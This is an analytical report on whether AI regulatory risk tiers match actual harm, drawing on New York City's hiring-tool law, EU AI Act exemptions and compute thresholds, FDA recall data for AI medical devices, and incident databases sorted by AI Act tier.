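In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required for testing autonomous vehicles. Uber argued that it did not need one because a person sat at the wheel and monitored the car. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles rejected this argument and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber moved the cars to Arizona. In March 2018 one of its test cars there killed a pedestrian, and federal investigators found that the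 safety driver had been watching a video on a phone.

There was a person at the wheel, but that didn't ensure that anyone was watching the road. Tesla made a related argument to California officials in 2020, describing its system for city streets as driver assistance that needs constant supervision. The state did not require an autonomous testing permit for it. An alert driver makes such a car safer, so a lower tier can be justified if drivers actually supervise.

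Under the AI Act, a human reviewer makes less difference to the tier. If a system's intended purpose is listed in Annex III, human intervention does not by itself take the system out of the high-risk tier, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Act already requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if promising it exempted a provider from the tier's other duties.

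### New York City's hiring law

New York City's rule on hiring software, by contrast, depends heavily on how much of the decision a human makes. The rule, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified. The audit must be independent and compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

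The law in effect creates two tiers, covered and uncovered tools. A tool is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the DCWP's rules, this means that the employer does at least one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment

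Suppose two employers use the same program to score applicants. The first weights the score at 40% and an interview and work experience at 30% each, so its tool is covered. The second weights the score at 32% and the other two criteria at 34% each, so its tool is not covered if the employer never uses the score to overrule anything. The program has the same biases in both firms, and applicants can't see the weights.

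Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. *Null Compliance* (2024) examines what they did after that decision. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
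| Not listing jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample was mainly firms that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ. But a separate count in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) was also low, with nineteen audits published in the law's first six months.

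These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. *Null Compliance* gives seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is not covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. It may send notices by email or post, or the documents may be online but too hard to find. Some of these are violations and others are lawful, but an outsider cannot tell which one applies, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

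The number of employers that used covered tools is unknown. If only the 14 employers with local jobs and a posted audit used them, the publication rate among covered employers with local jobs was 100%. If 20% of the 267 employers used them, the rate was about 26%, and if 60% did, it was about 9%. These figures assume that no employer published an audit voluntarily, but one posted an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

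When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This choice lawfully avoids the duties and removes whatever risk the tools posed to applicants there.

There are also signs that some employers withheld bad results. The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, which divide a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Only nine were below 0.8, the level below which American regulators conventionally suspect discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish the results. One employer in New York had removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups,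 though it may have stopped using the tool.

This is unsurprising given employers' incentives. Penalties for violations range from $500 to $1,500 a day, and *Null Compliance* calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Publishing a poor result could help federal regulators or rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. The law does not ban biased tools, so an employer with a poor audit may take on more legal risk by publishing it than by withholding it.

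Violations were also unlikely to be detected. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state. The comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. A lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

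The DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The comptroller's findings are good evidence of weak enforcement, but they do not show how many employers wrongly decided that the law did not cover them. Finding out would require evidence of how employers weigh the scores. The DCWP has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which could provide it. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

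### Exemptions under the AI Act

Exemption claims are somewhat easier to trace under the AI Act, because providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption must register their systems. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have abolished this requirement. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion in January 2026, warning that the change would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption when they shouldn't. The legislators kept the requirement in a reduced form.

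According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, an exempt provider must still register its contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, whether the system is on the market, and which of the exemption's conditions it meets. The amendment removed the requirements for "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption and a list of member states where the system was available, both of which appear in a copy of the original wording from the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

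The European Union justifies the change in its amending regulation as a way to cut costs and make registration more proportionate without weakening protection. The saving is probably small, since providers must still write the full assessment and give it to authorities that request it. The lost information could matter more, because Article 80(8), reproduced by activeMind.legal, lets authorities use the database to decide which systems to check. They will now see which ground a provider claims, such as a "narrow procedural task", but not the reasons for the claim. A national authority also can't tell from the entry whether the system is on sale in its country.

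The database also omits systems whose providers decide that the use isn't on the list at all, because a provider registers an exemption only after accepting that its system has a listed use. Researchers met the same problem in New York, where most employers who replied said that the law did not apply to them.

The Act treats mistaken classification differently from deliberate evasion. An authority that finds a system in the wrong tier can order the provider to comply, and the provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline. The European Commission's *Article 80* sets out a separate fine for a provider that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. Providers that make honest mistakes avoid this separate fine, but an authority has to establish the provider's motive to impose it, which lowers the expected penalty for evasion.

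A provider can also avoid the high-risk duties by launching a system before they apply. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Digital Omnibus postponed the start for Annex III systems to December 2027, which gave providers 16 more months to launch products on these terms. Launching early and then avoiding major changes is lawful, but an identical system launched a month after the duties start would have to meet all of them.

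### The new definition of a safety component

The 2026 amendments also redefined "safety component", which changed when AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices counts as high-risk. Legislators said they were concerned that the old definition could place more systems in the high-risk tier than the Act's approach to risk justified.

A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to the recitals, the provider determines that purpose. Software doesn't qualify if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

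One objection is that this gives firms another description they can adjust to get a lower tier. For example, a company could describe its lift-door control software as a tool for reducing waiting times. If regulators accepted that description, the software would avoid the high-risk tier even though a fault could crush someone's hand.

The operative text of the Digital Omnibus limits this by keeping an alternative test from the original Act, under which a component is also a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers health and safety. The Omnibus adds that this test overrides the exclusions for optimisation and convenience, so the lift program would still be a safety component, whatever its maker calls it. Software that only predicts which floors will be busy probably would not be, if a separate system controls the doors and brakes.

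Engineers can test what happens when a component fails, so this part of the definition is harder to manipulate than a stated purpose. But the provider still performs the first analysis and may conclude that a backup system makes a dangerous failure impossible. An authority would need technical knowledge of the product to challenge that conclusion. The new definition will reduce over-classification, but it will allow more under-classification the less often authorities check those analyses.

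### Clustering below compute thresholds

For general-purpose AI models, the main boundary is 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, above which the systemic-risk duties apply. A developer can stay below it by training a slightly smaller model, but not by rewriting the model's description.

Firms respond to numerical thresholds when the saving is large enough. Many French labour rules begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

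The same test would work for AI models. Researchers could compare the number of models trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations with the number trained with 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Each range covers a doubling of compute, so the counts should be fairly similar if developers didn't respond to the law. A large excess in the lower range that appeared only after developers knew about the threshold would suggest that they were avoiding it. No one appears to have published such a test.

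The limited evidence suggests that the leading developers did not restrict training to stay below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in July 2024, after the EU had adopted the threshold. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. This fits the incentive model. Training at that scale costs tens of millions of dollars, and a developer with a less capable model could lose many customers, so the lost sales would probably exceed the cost of the extra duties.

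Smaller developers have more reason to stay below the threshold, but a model just under it isn't evidence that its developer deliberately avoided crossing it. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters used for each token (a piece of text) multiplied by the number of training tokens. By this formula, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Meta released it alongside the version far above the threshold, so the smaller size gave the company little legal protection. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but limited access to advanced chips is a more likely reason for the lower figure than European law.

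Developers can also get more ability from the same amount of training compute, for instance by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models count compute spent on generating synthetic training data, so this is less useful for staying under the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Stopping just below the threshold also has less benefit because the Commission can still designate a model there as posing systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not.

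Modest clustering would be hard to detect in any case. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

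## Recalls and injuries involving AI-enabled medical devices

AI-enabled medical devices are the one large group of AI products that already has both legal risk tiers and a public recall record. The FDA publishes a list of them, which it compiles mainly by searching its decision documents for AI-related terms. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 entries on the list as of October 2026. The FDA authorised 335 of them in 2025. About three-quarters are radiology products, such as software that flags suspected tumours on scans. Each entry is one authorisation, so two versions of a product can appear separately. The paper estimates that the list covers 1,195 distinct devices.

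### Nearly every device is in the same class

| Route to market | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| PMA | 21 | 1.3% |

The list does not give device classes. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) looked up the classes of the 691 devices authorised by July 2023 for *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* and recorded all of them as class II, even the three with a PMA.

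A tier that contains every product can't distinguish dangerous products from safe ones. Its relative risk can't be calculated because there is no second tier to compare its recall rate with. Its sensitivity is 100% however the products perform, and its AUC is 0.5 because every pair of products is tied.

Sorting entries by route to market would add little to predicting recalls. If 5% of the 1,614 entries had a recall, there would be 81 recalled entries. Even if these included all 21 PMA entries, PMA entries would make up only 26% of the total, and the AUC would be 0.63. If PMA entries were instead 2.5 times as likely to have a recall as the rest, as in Dubin and colleagues' 2021 cohort, they would make up about 3% of the recalled entries.

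The 510(k) route helps explain why so many AI-enabled devices are in class II. When the FDA puts a new type of product in that class through the de novo process, later products can use it as a predicate. Alshahrani found that 22 de novo decisions had led to 181 later clearances in this way. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the AI devices with 510(k) clearance descend from devices without AI. For these devices, the recall history of earlier predicates may contain little evidence about the AI component.

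### Recalls in the first year

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 devices then on the list with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them. The study counted each pairing of a recall number and a device, so one recall that covers three listed devices counts three times.

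| Problem | Recalls | Units recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delayed or lost function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Manufacturers began 79 of the recalls (43.4%) within 12 months of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This percentage is a share of recalls; only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. News reports have mistakenly described the finding as a doubled recall rate.

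The share of recalls that come early also depends on how long researchers follow the devices. If 2% of devices had a recall in each year on sale, a ten-year study would find a tenth of the recalls in the first year, and a two-year study would find half. Alshahrani's counts by year imply that at least a third of the 950 devices had been on sale for less than two years.

Lee and colleagues also estimated, after allowing for unequal follow-up, that 3.4% of AI devices had a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The rate fell from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year in the next two and 0.9% a year in the two after that, so the risk of a first recall does seem highest soon after clearance. They do not give the same estimates for other devices, so it is unclear whether AI devices are unusual in this respect.

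A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Other studies, including *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), give somewhat different counts.

| Study | Devices | Devices with a recall | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
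| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not given |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |

The samples overlap heavily, so much of the difference probably comes from how each group matched devices to recalls. Totals also depend on a few products. In Lin and colleagues' data, one device had 27 recalls, and three devices accounted for 41% of the total. None of the three studies reports how many recalls were class I, so they do not show how dangerous the faults were.

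### Clinical validation and publicly traded makers

Lee and colleagues checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported a clinical validation, meaning a test on past patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for specialty, type of company and period of clearance. Among recalled devices, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, and the others about two.

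This is weaker evidence for the value of testing than it may appear. A manufacturer may have run a test that the summary leaves out. Older summaries are less complete. Lin and colleagues found that summaries stated how well the device worked for 24% of devices from before 2021 and 36% of later ones. Older devices have also had more time to be recalled, and the adjustment for age only divided devices into those cleared before 2020 and those cleared later.

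The study found an even stronger association between recalls and company ownership. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products too early.

Company size is at least as plausible an explanation. Large public companies such as Siemens Healthineers and GE HealthCare sell scanners to hospitals around the world, where many people can notice a fault. These companies also have more staff to investigate complaints and file recalls. The analysis did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device or whether it was a machine or only software.

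### What separates recalled devices from the rest

Whether a device includes hardware matters a great deal. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues.

| Characteristic | Recalled, with it | Recalled, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Combines software and hardware | 29 of 239 (12.1%) | 14 of 664 (2.1%) |
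| No clinical performance study | 17 of 218 (7.8%) | 13 of 505 (2.6%) |
| Ineligible for third-party review | 19 of 466 (4.1%) | 24 of 437 (5.5%) |

(The second row leaves out 180 devices for which this information was missing.)

After adjustment, devices that combined software and hardware had 4.5 times the hazard of recall (95% interval 1.9 to 10.7). This characteristic alone identifies 67% of recalled devices and has an AUC of 0.72, so it separates recalled devices from the rest far better than device class does.

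A machine has more parts that can fail, many of them unrelated to AI. Lin and colleagues' list of AI-enabled device recalls includes recalls for a faulty tilt mechanism, a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans.

The association between clinical studies and recalls was much weaker in Ren and colleagues' model. Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but their adjusted risk in the first year was only about a third higher. For devices with missing information, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. The abstract still reports an increased likelihood of recall because Ren and colleagues accepted any association with at least an 80% probability of being real. However, their model pulls weak estimates towards zero to avoid false positives, so it may understate the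 benefit of clinical studies. Lee and colleagues' higher figure could partly reflect hardware, which their model did not include.

Eligibility for third-party review, which is closed to high-risk and de novo devices, was the closest measure to device class that Ren and colleagues tested. Ineligible devices had a lower recall rate in the raw data. After adjustment their rate was higher, but the interval was wide and included no difference.

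In Lin and colleagues' data, devices with an adverse event report were much more likely to have been recalled (14 of 36, or 39%) than devices without one (26 of 655, or 4%). A regulator could use these reports to predict recalls only if the reports came first, and the published comparison does not separate reports made before a recall from those made after it. A recall can itself prompt users to report problems.

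### Reports of malfunctions and injuries

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices with 510(k) clearance. Of these, 594 (63%) involved two products, a bioMérieux laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood sugar meter that works with a phone app. They write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in their table the four most-reported product types account for only 82%.

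About 91% of the reports described malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. Another 84 reports described injuries and two described deaths. Both people who died had used the blood sugar meter, but neither report attributed the death to it.

Problems reported as device faults were often caused by a person's mistake. One user of the meter had inserted an expired cartridge of test strips. In another case, a heart analysis by the company HeartFlow wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its analysts, not its software. Babic and colleagues found many such cases but could not calculate their share, because the FDA's database has no field for user or analyst error. They also cite Correia et al., who found in reports from 2015 to 2021 that user errors were particularly likely to cause harm.

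A user's mistake can still be a sign of poor design. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that presents a patient's diabetes risk as log odds, a statistical scale that most people would struggle to convert into a probability. Doctors could misdiagnose patients even though the algorithm worked as intended.

Case reports can also miss errors that appear only across many patients. Suppose a program estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The estimates are badly wrong, since about 80 patients should have had the disease. But a doctor who sees just one of the patients without it has no malfunction to report, because even if the estimates were accurate, about 20 of the 100 patients would not have the disease.

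### The Reuters investigation

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of AI in surgery and other medical devices, available from Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to the system in 2021, about three years after it went on sale.

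Before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. From then until November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any injury.

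The reports rose from about three a year to about 25. Judging whether the AI made operations more dangerous requires knowing how many operations surgeons performed with each version. If use grew by the same proportion as the reports, the rate per operation would not have changed. Publicity about the injuries could also have led more hospitals to report. Still, comparing the same product before and after a software change is a reasonable way to look for harm, and the increase is large enough to justify collecting the numbers of operations.

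Two other manufacturers disputed what reports about their products meant:

- At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, that some of the other incidents were problems with displaying data, and that no patient was harmed.
- One report claimed that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, mislabelled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report "does not indicate any safety issue".

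Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list, of which at least 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. This share doesn't measure how often AI was at fault, because some of the 115 may describe ordinary software bugs, and some of the remaining reports may describe a wrong answer from a device without mentioning an algorithm.

The investigation also found that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit had left or lost their jobs since early 2025. The health department said the FDA holds AI-enabled devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting. If the FDA misses more faults because it has fewer reviewers, recall rates for recent devices could rise even if the technology has not become more dangerous.

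### What carries over to AI outside medicine

The causes of recalls give some idea of which lessons apply to other AI products. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared the causes the FDA recorded for recalls of AI-enabled devices with those for other 510(k) devices.

| Recorded cause | AI-enabled devices (162 recalls) | Other 510(k) devices (43,100 recalls) |
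|---|---|---|
| Software, all causes | 46% | 9% |
| Faulty material or component | 1% | 11% |
| Packaging | 0% | 6% |
| Contamination | 0% | 1% |
| Poorly controlled changes, including to software | 7% | 5% |
| Use error | 1% | 1% |

Software faults probably account for more than 46% of recalls of AI-enabled devices, because manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. Lin and colleagues classified the stated reasons for recalls themselves and put the share at 75%.

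Much of the general device record therefore has little bearing on a hiring tool or a credit model, because it concerns physical defects such as torn sterile packaging. Software faults are more relevant. One recalled medical program could bring up another patient's scans during a comparison, and recruitment software could mix up two candidates in the same way. However, this kind of mix-up is an ordinary programming error, and the recall categories do not separate such errors from mistakes in what a model has learned.

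The problem of regulating changes after release also applies to AI products outside medicine. The FDA has traditionally reviewed a device as it exists at one point in time, but manufacturers expect to keep updating AI software. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the law now lets a manufacturer submit a plan describing its intended changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Providers of most other AI products can update them without asking any regulator, so a safe product may become dangerous with no official record of when it changed.

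Recall counts may also understate software problems, because manufacturers can fix faults through updates that they don't label as recalls. Lee and colleagues could not count these fixes. A manufacturer has to visit hospitals to repair a scanner but may only need to send out a new version to repair a program. Most AI products other than medical devices have no comparable recall system.

The 664 software-only products in Ren and colleagues' data are the closest match to AI outside medicine. Manufacturers recalled 14 of them (2.1%), too few to show what predicts a recall. Applying that rate to other AI would also be a mistake, because the FDA reviewed these products before sale, most of them do one narrow task, and a clinician usually sees the result before anyone acts on it. A hiring program, by contrast, may reject an applicant without anyone reviewing the result.

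The record is even less useful for chatbots. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind them, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how it should regulate such devices. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the paper outlines a possible framework for assessing their risk on two axes and suggests matching the amount of monitoring after sale to the risk. If the FDA recorded those ratings for each device, researchers could test whether they predict recalls better than the current device class, which is the same for almost every AI device.

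## AI incidents sorted by the tiers of the EU AI Act

Outside medicine, AI products fall into several tiers of the EU AI Act, so researchers can at least ask which tier the recorded harm comes from. The European Commission sorted 3,791 incidents for its first yearly review of the Act's lists, and a group at MIT has used a language model to label the incidents in the AI Incident Database. In both counts, most incidents lie outside the high-risk tier, though it is much less clear that most of the harm does.

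### The Commission's first review

Article 112(1) requires the Commission to check every year whether the Act's bans (Article 5) and its list of high-risk uses (Annex III) need changing. The first review was due in August 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2026) of the news service MLex. The Commission published it on 20 May 2026 as *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026). The report does not cover the product laws in Annex I. It also does not consider whether Annex III needs new areas, which the Commission has until August 2028 to review.

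The Commission consulted member states, analysed 547 responses to a public consultation held in June and July 2025, and examined incident databases. Most member states that replied saw no need for changes yet, largely because the rules were too new to judge. About a fifth of respondents to the public consultation wanted additions to Annex III, and just over a tenth wanted more bans.

The incidents came from the OECD's news-based monitor and spanned 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. The Commission sorted them into six categories, two of which share the last row of the table.

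| Category | Approximate share | Typical incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost 50% | Privacy violations, copyright disputes, military uses |
| Annex I | 10% | Harm from medical devices and self-driving vehicles |
| Article 5, or similar practices | 20% | Emotion recognition at work, sexual deepfakes, scams |
| Areas listed in Annex III | 10% | Police facial recognition, CV scanning, flagging benefit claims as fraud |
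| Transparency duties, or risks that had not yet caused harm | Just over 10% | Deepfakes without a watermark |

The Commission reports only that it closely examined "around 30%" of incidents, and that about two-thirds of these related to Article 5 and one-third to Annex III. The table's 20% (roughly 760 incidents) and 10% (roughly 380) are calculated from those figures, and the last row covers the remaining incidents.

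Under Annex III, a system is high-risk only if it has one of the specific uses listed within each area. The European Commission found that a "substantial portion" of the incidents in these areas probably did involve a listed use. Others involved uses that seemed less dangerous than the listed ones, such as cameras that detect traffic offences or measure crowds. A "considerable number" were not clearly covered by any listed use. The share of incidents that involved high-risk uses under Annex III was therefore below 10%, but the Commission gives no exact figure.

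The Commission deliberately chose vague terms. The monitor's entries are short summaries of news stories and often lack the facts needed to classify a system. The Commission also cautions that the databases are incomplete and unverified, and that many of the incidents happened outside Europe. It does not report how many people sorted the incidents or how often they agreed.

The largest category also combines military AI incidents with privacy incidents. The Act does not apply to military AI, but it can apply to a system that violates privacy. The Commission set many privacy incidents aside because EU privacy law deals with them, even though some may have involved high-risk systems. If so, the shares for Annexes I and III are too low.

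The Commission expects the Act to reduce harm in the Annex I category once the relevant rules apply. This is plausible for medical devices, but any reduction in harm from self-driving vehicles would have to come mainly from changes to vehicle law.

### The MIT tracker

The language-model tool that Mylius described in 2025 is now part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The tracker puts 5% of incidents in the prohibited tier, 26% in the high-risk tier and the remaining 69% in the two lower tiers. An earlier version put 3% in the prohibited tier and 35% in the high-risk tier.

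The fall from 35% to 26% probably reflects a change in labelling more than a change in AI. The earlier version attributed 426 incidents, or 35% of the total, to malicious actors, so it must have covered about 1,220 incidents. It also labelled 35% of incidents high-risk, which is about 430. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and 26% of that is about 420. The tracker therefore grew by nearly 400 incidents while the number labelled high-risk did not grow. At least some of the new incidents likely involved high-risk systems, so the software has probably moved some older incidents to other tiers.

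The shares may soon change again, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to relabel its whole database. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight language models labelled the same ten incidents. The models did worse on the AI Act's tiers than on any other label, and four of them agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. Clearer instructions brought the best model up to the experts' level, but only on the ten incidents that the group had used to improve the instructions.

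| | European Commission | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3,791 from the OECD monitor, January 2024 to May 2025 | About 1,600 from the AI Incident Database, all years |
| Categories | Six, including "outside the Act" | The Act's four risk levels |
| Prohibited | About 20%, including similar practices that may be legal | 5% |
| High-risk | At most about 20% (Annex I and Annex III areas) | 26% |
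| Everything else | About 60% | 69% |

The two counts differ most on prohibited practices. The Commission was deciding whether to propose new bans, so it included practices that seemed harmful enough to consider banning. The MIT tool applies the existing tiers. It also must assign a tier to every incident, including those the Commission would set aside, such as a copyright dispute or a military accident.

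They are closer on the high-risk tier, with shares of up to 20% and 26%. These shares estimate the tier's sensitivity, meaning the proportion of all recorded harm that falls in it, but a fatal crash counts the same as an embarrassing chatbot reply.

Neither source publishes shares weighted by severity. The MIT tracker scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and its charts can be filtered by severity and by tier, but its published findings do not combine the two. Any weighted result would depend heavily on how much harm each step of the scale represents. If high-risk incidents typically scored 4 and all others 2, adding up the scores would give the high-risk tier 41% of the harm. If each step meant ten times as much harm, the tier's share would be 97%. The scores are also uncertain, since the two experts in the pilot agreed even less about severity than about tiers.

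### Deepfakes, fraud and disinformation

Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Many of these incidents are scams. The earlier version of the initiative's tracker classified 329 incidents, about 27% of the total, as fraud or targeted manipulation. Malicious actors were responsible for 57% of the incidents reported in 2025.

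The share of fraud among AI incidents depends on where the news comes from. Zhang and colleagues found only 12% in RiskNet, but two-thirds of the reports they grouped into incidents came from one purchased collection of Chinese news.

Transparency duties are normally the only ones that apply to a voice-cloning tool or an image generator, and they do little to prevent fraud. A criminal who imitates someone's daughter on the phone will not disclose that the voice is fake, and a hidden mark in the audio helps only if a device checks for it during the call.

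Article 5 may already ban some scams. It prohibits AI that uses deceptive techniques to cause significant harm, and the European Commission thinks this could cover a deepfake that impersonates a family member. Authorities would have to show that the financial harm was significant and that the AI system plausibly caused it. The Commission wants to see how member states interpret "significant" before it considers changing the text.

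Political disinformation was the main type of incident that fell within an Annex III area without clearly matching a listed use. Annex III lists AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but a general video generator is not intended for that purpose, even if someone uses it to make a fake speech by a candidate. The Commission pointed to other rules that partly address the problem, including the transparency duties and EU laws on online platforms and political advertising. It also promised to clarify in its guidelines which systems count as intended to influence voters.

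In each of these cases, the product's tier depends on the use its provider sells it for, but the harm comes from what somebody else does with it. Moving all image generators to the high-risk tier would cover the products behind many incidents, but it would also impose the same duties on tools that people mostly use for holiday cards and advertisements.

### Companion and wellbeing chatbots

Chatbots can cause harm when people use them as intended, so this harm is harder to blame on criminals. One member state asked the Commission whether self-help chatbots, which offer emotional support but are not sold as medical devices, should be high-risk. Several respondents to the consultation raised the same concern about AI companions.

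The European Commission decided to monitor these products and collect more evidence before considering a change. It gave several reasons:

- A chatbot marketed for treating a specific mental health condition is probably a medical device, which device law already controls.
- The most harmful chatbots may already be banned, if they manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities.
- A chatbot designed to recognise users' emotions is already high-risk.
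- Providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and EU laws on platforms and personal data may also apply.

Most other self-help chatbots do not match any use listed in Annex III. The Commission classified some therapy chatbots, but its reasons leave out many products that people use for the same purpose. Smith (2026) overstates this gap in *The Commission reviewed its AI list* by calling therapy chatbots the product the Commission "couldn't classify".

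Device law depends on how a product is marketed, so a provider can avoid it by selling companionship instead of treatment, much as makers of fitness bands describe their products as wellness tools. To apply the bans, an authority would have to prove manipulation or exploitation as well as actual or likely harm, which might be difficult when a chatbot just agrees with whatever a distressed user says. Disclosure helps users who think a person is replying, but many people who become attached to an AI companion already know it is software.

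Another weakness of the plan to wait for evidence is that the reporting duty in Article 73 does not cover lower-tier chatbots. Evidence about them will come mostly from journalists, researchers, courts and whatever companies choose to publish.

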